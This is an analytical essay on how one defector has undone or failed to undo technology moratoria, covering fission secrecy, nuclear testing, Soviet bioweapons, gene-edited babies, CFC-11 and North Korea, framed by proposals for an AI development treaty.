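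The comparison with medicines fits Plan A's chip rules better than it fits the MIRI treaty. The treaty would have governments track where certain researchers live and work, place auditors inside some organisations, and forbid people to teach or publish banned methods. MIRI sees a closer precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In a 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk" and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think racing to superintelligence makes both authoritarian rule and catastrophe more likely.

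The proposed research ban is partly meant to avoid having to monitor ordinary computers later. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall below a single chip within three years to prevent the same capabilities. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips in private hands, and eventually for consumer computers. A government that refused to restrict research would have to choose between that kind of search and letting the moratorium lapse.

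## When has one defector undone a moratorium?

Attempts to restrain dangerous technology have failed because one party continued. In 1939 a few physicists tried to prevent the publication of research on nuclear fission, but a laboratory in Paris published anyway and the pact never formed. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a halt of almost three years, and the United States then resumed too. From 1975 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that stayed in force throughout.

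### The fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei, and a chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one other on average. If each fission released two neutrons, more than half of them would have to split another nucleus, but if it released three and a half, 29% would be enough. The number of neutrons per fission was therefore worth keeping secret from Nazi Germany.

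Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared such a discovery since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that on February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose group in Paris could do the key experiment. Szilard made no firm request, but said that some scientists in New York might propose withholding their results and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and had answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

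The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then pressed for secrecy again. Fermi was still opposed but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. When they learned of the French article, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy eventually, because the Americans could read the French results without sharing their own.

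On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr of Denmark went along despite doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work. The main group that had not yet agreed was the French.

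Joliot's group called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect, emitted seconds after fission. Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish at once.

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, blames the refusal on the publication of a single letter. Weart, working from private papers and interviews, found several reasons:

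- The French pictured a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium and thought it many years away, if it was possible at all. They expected nuclear power much sooner.
- Joliot believed in open science.
- They did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia supported.
- If a rival published first, they might lose the credit and the money for their work on nuclear power.
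- They doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

Some of these reasons were selfish, but others were honest judgements that Fermi and Bohr shared. Weart thinks a letter from either of them, or from a leading American, might have made the scheme more believable. Even then, the secret might have leaked, and newspapers were already writing about chain reactions. Weart still judges that Szilard came "within an inch of success".

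The breach was itself a publication, so nobody needed to detect it. The Columbia group released its own papers, and on April 22 the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research, and the news may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The French got the credit they wanted, but Germany conquered France 14 months later and two of Joliot's closest collaborators fled to England.

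### Why secrecy worked in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that until then the French and Fermi had engaged in "a kind of collaboration by publication".

American journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked a government committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the physicists could censor themselves. Some had already started. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor, and Columbia's George Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in reactors. In late May, Louis Turner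 of Princeton delayed a paper that predicted plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

Then, on June 15, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists about a new element made from uranium. They had not realised that the element was the first step towards Turner's plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the breach, and support for censorship grew, whereas the French article of 1939 had convinced Fermi that secrecy was pointless. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks Breit's group controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

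The war made the difference, since by then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan also had practical advantages over Szilard's. It came from a respected institution, promised authors eventual publication with the original date, and needed cooperation only from the editors of one country's journals.

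Weart suggests that Fermi's carbon measurement could have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Some later historians think German army scientists knew that purer carbon would work and rejected it because of the cost, in which case the secret mattered less. Breit's scheme restricted what others could learn but did not stop research, and the United States went on to build the bomb.

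### The test moratorium of 1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests without a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) tell the history of the halt from declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The three countries had exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere since 1953, and people around the world feared the fallout. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on October 31.

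All three rushed to finish tests before the talks began. The Soviet Union continued until November 3, four days after the last American test, but the United States kept to the halt. After the agreed year passed, the halt rested only on public declarations. Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged on January 3, 1960, not to test unless the Western nations did.

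Six weeks later France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara, and it tested three more by April 1961. France had never accepted the moratorium, and neither superpower resumed testing in response. A few explosions by a new nuclear power did not change the balance between countries that had tested hundreds of bombs, and they did not threaten the United States and Britain, which were France's allies. Khrushchev could have claimed that a Western nation had broken the condition of his pledge, but he waited another 18 months to resume testing. The Soviet government mentioned the French tests when it resumed, though by then it had stronger reasons.

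### The Soviet breach

On August 31, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 31 tests over the following three months, while another American count is 45 tests in 65 days. One of the bombs, at about 50 megatons, remains the most powerful ever exploded.

A test series on that scale takes months to prepare. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the largest bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists of the decision to resume testing in July, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The preparations broke no promise, because the halt covered only explosions. They also gave the other parties no clear warning.

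The United States was much less ready because it had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place ten days later. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the breach, although the United States had detected it immediately. The delay was not disastrous, because the United States already had a large and varied arsenal that the Soviet tests could not make useless.

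Historians give different reasons for the Soviet decision. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) attributes it to the deadlock over inspections at the Geneva talks. Burr and Montford emphasise pressure from the Soviet military and the crisis over West Berlin. The deadlock alone does not explain the timing, because the talks had been in trouble for more than a year, since the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960.

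The Soviet Union also had less to gain from a halt. In November 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe, an adviser to Eisenhower, told the State Department that the United States was ahead and had weapons of "every type in every yield". A permanent halt would have preserved that lead. Inspections can also expose the weakness of a country that is behind, even if it isn't cheating. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

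American restraint was also weakening. The military and the weapons laboratories had pressed for tests throughout the halt, and in a Gallup poll taken in July 1961, before the Soviet announcement, Americans favoured testing by two to one. The Soviet breach ended the debate, because the halt made little sense to the United States if its main rival was testing. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, declared that the country had "no other choice". At first he ordered only tests that produced no fallout, and he left open until September 9 an offer to ban tests that did. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

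### From the broken halt to the 1963 treaty

A treaty might have replaced the moratorium before it collapsed, but the parties could not agree on inspections. In 1958 experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. A few months later, new American data suggested that underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Soviet delegation was right to object, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come to light.

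The two sides then argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. In 1959 American officials discussed 100 inspections a year. By the early 1960s they were asking for 20, then 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept 2 or 3. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had thought an imperfect system was good enough if it deterred cheating, but conservative senators wanted one that nobody could evade.

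In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both more eager for a test ban. They got around their dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, 1963, bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which countries can detect without sending inspectors onto each other's territory. Burr and Montford consider it a success for public health but a failure as arms control, because underground testing became routine and the superpowers kept developing weapons.

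Kennedy also hoped the treaty would restrain China, which was working on its first bomb. He told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. China tested one in October 1964. Neither China nor France signed the treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere for years, but the three original parties never did so again.

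### Biological weapons under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The British draft had included a ban on research and provision for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), written testimony to the US Congress, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing, so it was already planning to break the convention when it joined.

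The programme employed about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities, many of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists used new genetic engineering methods to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. At least seven factories were ready for wartime production and together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though its stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

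One motive for the Soviet biological weapons program was to get money for science. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and he reportedly said the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas is not certain the quotation is genuine.

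Zilinskas also thinks the Soviet side distrusted President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that American work was continuing in secret. American agencies had encouraged this belief by sending false reports of a hidden programme through a double agent until mid-1971. But Leitenberg, after interviewing former officials, concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, and Soviet intelligence never found a hidden programme. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials must have known the Americans had stopped. The leaders were probably seeking an advantage over a rival that had disarmed, though the scientists may have thought they were keeping up with one that was cheating.

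### How it stayed secret

Leitenberg reports in lecture slides for the University of Maryland (2013) that only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had clearance to know that its purpose was offensive. If the same proportion held everywhere, about 460 people in the whole programme had that clearance. The first senior scientist to expose the programme did so 14 and a half years after the convention took effect, which is roughly one disclosure per 6,700 person-years among people with clearance. Inspectors who expected one in a thousand of them to disclose it each year would have been far too optimistic. The true rate among people who knew was probably even lower, since many scientists without clearance must have guessed.

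An accident nearly revealed the programme much earlier. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt.

Even then, American officials disagreed about what the outbreak proved. In the State Department's 1980 *Intelligence Assessment*, most of the agencies involved saw a high probability that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production. The convention allows defensive research, so a release of anthrax did not by itself prove a violation. The Harvard biologist Matthew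 Meselson, who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible as late as 1989, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992. He, Guillemin and colleagues interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the week of the accident (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 but rarely again that month. A few milligrams of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak, though American intelligence analysts thought pounds must have been released.

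Meselson's team published its proof 15 years after the accident. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where it built a plant that could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days.

### What the other parties did

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain and described the programme from the inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal Soviet papers showing that a senior official briefed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, the day after the protest. The Soviet government still kept denying that it had biological weapons.

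American and British leaders and officials raised the matter up to 15 times by July 1991. They avoided a public confrontation because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was struggling to hold the Soviet Union together and had agreed to large cuts in other weapons. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the biological weapons stockpile because it expected a planned ban on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The military delayed the destruction until late 1989, and advanced research continued.

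Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States that year with further details. Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and nobody outside Russia knew whether the work had stopped.

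The Soviet Union had built weapons the convention banned, but what it gained from them is unclear. Its bombers could not have carried them to the continental United States outside Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could deliver them. Europe and China were more likely targets, though historians still do not know when or how the Soviet military meant to attack them.

The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme even after it learned that the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention. It had given up these weapons before the convention existed, without demanding that the Soviet Union do the same, so the breach did not undermine its reasons for doing without them. The United States also did little to make future breaches easier to detect. In 2001, after six years of negotiations on adding verification measures to the convention,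 it rejected the draft and withdrew its support for the effort.

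## When has a ban survived a defector?

The Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet bioweapons programme partly because the United States did not want to restart its own. Three other rules have survived a serious breach. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. From about 2013 factories, many of them in eastern China, made or used a gas that the ozone treaty had banned. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Hardly anyone copied these defectors, although not all of them failed.

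### The first edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on. The tool CRISPR made this fairly easy. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. This conditional moratorium had no treaty or inspectors to enforce it.

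In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos edited with CRISPR. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Neither girl got the natural mutation that protects some people, and one still had a working copy of the gene, so the edit may have done nothing for her.

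A second summit opened in Hong Kong that week, and its organisers called the claim "deeply disturbing". More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work in a joint letter. On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. The court found that the group had forged ethics documents and confirmed that a second pregnancy had produced a third edited child.

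All of this came too late to prevent the births, so the punishment could only discourage the next attempt. The project needed only a small team and the help of a fertility clinic, and nothing about it looked unusual from a distance. Several American scientists had known of the plan, but none raised a public alarm.

In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. No other laboratory has announced the birth of an edited child. In October 2026 Dir.bg's *Бившата жена на създателя на първите ГМО бебета започва бизнес с редакция* reported that there was still an international consensus that the procedure was too risky.

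He Jiankui created gene-edited babies but gained little else. The court said his group had wanted fame and money. No journal published the experiment, and his university dismissed him. He later set up a new laboratory in Beijing, but he has not founded an accepted branch of medicine.

### What a copycat would have gained

Other scientists had little reason to take the risks He Jiankui took, because parents can usually get what he offered more safely. Clinics can wash the sperm of a man with HIV so that his child does not catch the virus, and they can test embryos for inherited diseases and implant a healthy one.

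If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 25% chance of having the disease. The chance that all five embryos in a set of five have it is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If one parent has Huntington's disease, each embryo normally has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the chance that all five do is about 3%. Editing offers much more to couples who produce only one or two embryos. It would also help couples in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, because all their embryos would have it, but such couples are rare.

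The harm was also limited, though nobody can undo it. Three edited children do not noticeably change the human gene pool, and the edit does not spread any faster than an ordinary gene. A parent passes an altered copy of a gene to half of their children on average, so if people have two children each, the number of altered copies stays about the same from one generation to the next.

Both points might not hold if editing could make children more intelligent. Screening can only choose among the embryos a couple already has, while editing might raise intelligence further. Parents who saw others doing it might feel pressure to do the same. Nobody can do this yet, so the norm has survived only a breach that few people were tempted to repeat.

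### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Some investors are betting that the moratorium on embryo editing will end. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to produce smarter and stronger children. At the time, three American startups were interested in using the technology in pregnancies.

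Two of them have since closed. According to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither announced a scientific breakthrough. The third, Preventive, raised almost $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, is funding academic research on heritable editing and hopes to commercialise it eventually.

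Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes its laboratory in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie argues that editing could spare future generations diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. Screening already lets most couples avoid passing on these diseases, so the medical case for editing is narrower than these examples suggest.

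None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy, and doing so would be illegal in the United States. The American ban rests on a clause in the yearly budget that stops regulators from considering applications, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Meanwhile, permitted research is shortening the time a defector would need to break the ban. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. A team that can do this reliably in a dish has most of what it needs to produce a gene-edited baby.

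The companies are a greater danger to the moratorium than He Jiankui was, but they are mostly trying to change it openly. If they showed that editing was safe and persuaded the public to accept it, they would meet the condition set in 2015, and the moratorium would end as intended. It would fail if a company went abroad to start pregnancies before meeting that condition.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

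He Jiankui announced his own breach, but the factories that broke the ozone treaty had good reason to hide theirs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required all countries to stop making one of them, CFC-11, by 2010. CFC-11 had been used mainly to make insulating foam, and old foam still leaks some of it, so scientists expected emissions to fall gradually.

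Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, discovered the breach by measuring air far from any factory. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, with an average lifetime that they put at 57.5 years. The amount in the air therefore changes each year by

emissions − (amount in the air / 57.5).

Around 2012 the air held roughly 5,600 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). About 97 gigagrams broke down each year and about 54 were emitted, so the total fell by about 43 a year. If emissions rose to 67, the total would fall by only 30. The extra 13 gigagrams are about 0.2% of the CFC-11 in the air, but they slow its decline by almost a third, a change that careful measurements can detect.

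The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017. Montzka and colleagues saw the slowdown in all three of their instrument systems and estimated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about a quarter.

Either cheating or a change in the winds could have slowed the decline, since winds carry the gas to the upper atmosphere, where it breaks down. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half. Most industry is in the north, and air mixes slowly across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north. In computer simulations, changing winds alone did not widen the difference, though they might account for up to half of the estimated rise in emissions.

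Old foam might also have started to leak faster, for instance as people demolished buildings, but the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years and jump after 2012. Montzka and colleagues thought this improbable and concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing it to eastern China

The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

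In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed the search with data from two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather data to simulate how pollution travels, and worked out which emissions would produce the concentrations that the stations had measured. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* gives the researchers' account.

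This accounts for a large part of the global rise, but perhaps not all. The treaty's official scientific assessment, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), put eastern China's share at 60 ± 40%. The rest has no confirmed source, because few parts of the world have monitoring stations close enough downwind to identify one.

People on the ground found out who was using CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers in 2018, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. A factory owner in Shandong told the New York Times that CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes. Officials ordered him to close his plant while he was speaking to the reporter, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse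 gas traced to Chinese factories*.

Emissions fell soon after the discovery became public:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (gigagrams a year) |
|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 54 ± 3 |
| 2014–2016 | 67 ± 3 |
| 2018 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | about 52 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall in 2019, as it had for the rise. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that China's emissions of CFC-12, a related banned gas, have kept falling too.

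Emissions began to rise in 2013, but scientists didn't announce it until May 2018. By 2019 the excess had gone. The response was fast because the defectors were companies that their own government had the power to close. The government gained little from slightly cheaper foam, and protecting the companies would have embarrassed it. Some of the companies probably still got what they wanted, since they saved money for several years before the inspectors arrived.

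### A small breach and a large exemption

The harm from extra CFC-11 depends on the total amount, so a short breach did little damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added 120 to 440 gigagrams of emissions up to 2019. This will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic.

These figures imply a global delay of about three years for every 1,000 gigagrams. At 13 extra gigagrams a year, cheating would take 77 years to cause that much delay. It would actually take less time, because manufacturers sealed part of the illegal gas into foam that will leak for decades. Even so, the other parties had time to spend five years finding the problem.

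No other country is known to have returned to CFCs in response to the Chinese breach. Industry had already switched to substitutes, and a country that left the treaty would have lost the right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls. Poorer countries would also have lost funding. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a $695 million package for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

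Legal emissions now do more harm than the illegal ones did. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines what has happened since. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use of these chemicals as raw materials grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, it reports, the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions could be delayed by seven years. That is at least five times the worldwide delay from the CFC-11 breach.

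The treaty's detection system has not improved as much as one might expect after the episode. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them, or on measures against illegal trade. There is also an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls. The parties responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data.

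### North Korea leaves the treaty

The NPT allows only five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

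North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel and other aid. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on January 10, 2003, that it would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of the original notice period remained.

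North Korea's first nuclear test, on October 9, 2006, produced an explosion of less than one kiloton, which was small for a nuclear weapon. By then, other governments had had almost four years' warning. They used that time to negotiate, and in 2005 North Korea promised to give up its weapons. An attack might have stopped the programme, but North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to kill a great many people in retaliation.

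### What sanctions achieved

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. At first the sanctions covered mainly weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. They did not prevent North Korea from carrying out five more tests by September 2017. The last bomb it tested was well over a hundred times as powerful as the first.

In 2016 and 2017 the Council went much further, banning North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limiting its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China, by far North Korea's largest customer, bought about 88% less from it in 2018 than in 2017. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear complex if the United States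 agreed to lift most of these sanctions. The offer suggests that the sanctions hurt, but Kim did not offer to give up the weapons North Korea already had, and the talks failed.

The sanctions have weakened since. North Korea smuggles coal and oil between ships at sea, and American investigators blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single hack in 2025. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations.

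North Korea's government got what it most wanted, a weapon that makes an invasion extremely dangerous. Its officials often point to Iraq and Libya, whose leaders had no nuclear weapons and fell after foreign military intervention. Getting the weapon brought poverty and isolation, which the government was evidently willing to let its people bear.

### Why other states did not follow

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and none has acquired them since North Korea. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that these nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian. The institute estimates that North Korea has about 50, or 0.4% of the total.

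Most countries had no reason to respond to North Korea's bomb because it did not threaten them. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reason, but they are allies that the United States has promised to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so they would gain less from building their own. Suppose a bomb would be worth 10 to a threatened country, and American protection already provides 8 of that. Building one would then gain it only 2, and sanctions that set it back by 3 would deter it. If the country came to value American protection at only 5, a bomb would gain it 5, and the same sanctions would no longer be enough.

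South Korea shows how much depends on that protection. In opinion polls, around 70% of South Koreans have said they want their country to have nuclear weapons. In April 2023 its government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and the United States promised to consult it more closely about the possible use of American nuclear weapons. South Korea also depends on foreign trade far more than North Korea does, so the sanctions that failed to stop North Korea would cost it much more. Sanctions can therefore help to keep other countries in a pact even when they do not bring the defector back, though nobody can measure how many countries they have deterred, since most would not have built nuclear weapons anyway.

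North Korea's neighbours can also live with its bomb because the threat of retaliation gives North Korea a strong reason never to use it.

### The treaty in 2026

The NPT has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). That figure includes North Korea because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

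In May 2026, members of the NPT failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a joint statement at their regular review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that a single regional issue also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. None of the three failures was over North Korea. During the 2026 negotiations, an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme disappeared from the draft, along with any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula. Governments may have been trying to save the rest of the text, but the omission also made it easier to treat North Korea's arsenal as permanent.

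A single government can block a review conference's statement, which requires consensus, but a failed review does not end the treaty. The delegates still called the treaty the cornerstone of efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Aydogan (2026) reported in *UN chief 'disappointed' after nuclear treaty conference fails to reach agreement* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres regretted the loss of a "critical opportunity" to make the world safer. The next review is due in 2031.

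Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear powers and some of their allies for undermining the treaty. The final draft of the statement no longer urged the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026. It did mention the risk that the United States, Russia or China would resume nuclear testing. Countries that ignored North Korea's six tests would find tests by one of these three powers harder to ignore, because most of those countries depend on one of the three for protection or fear an attack by one.

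## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

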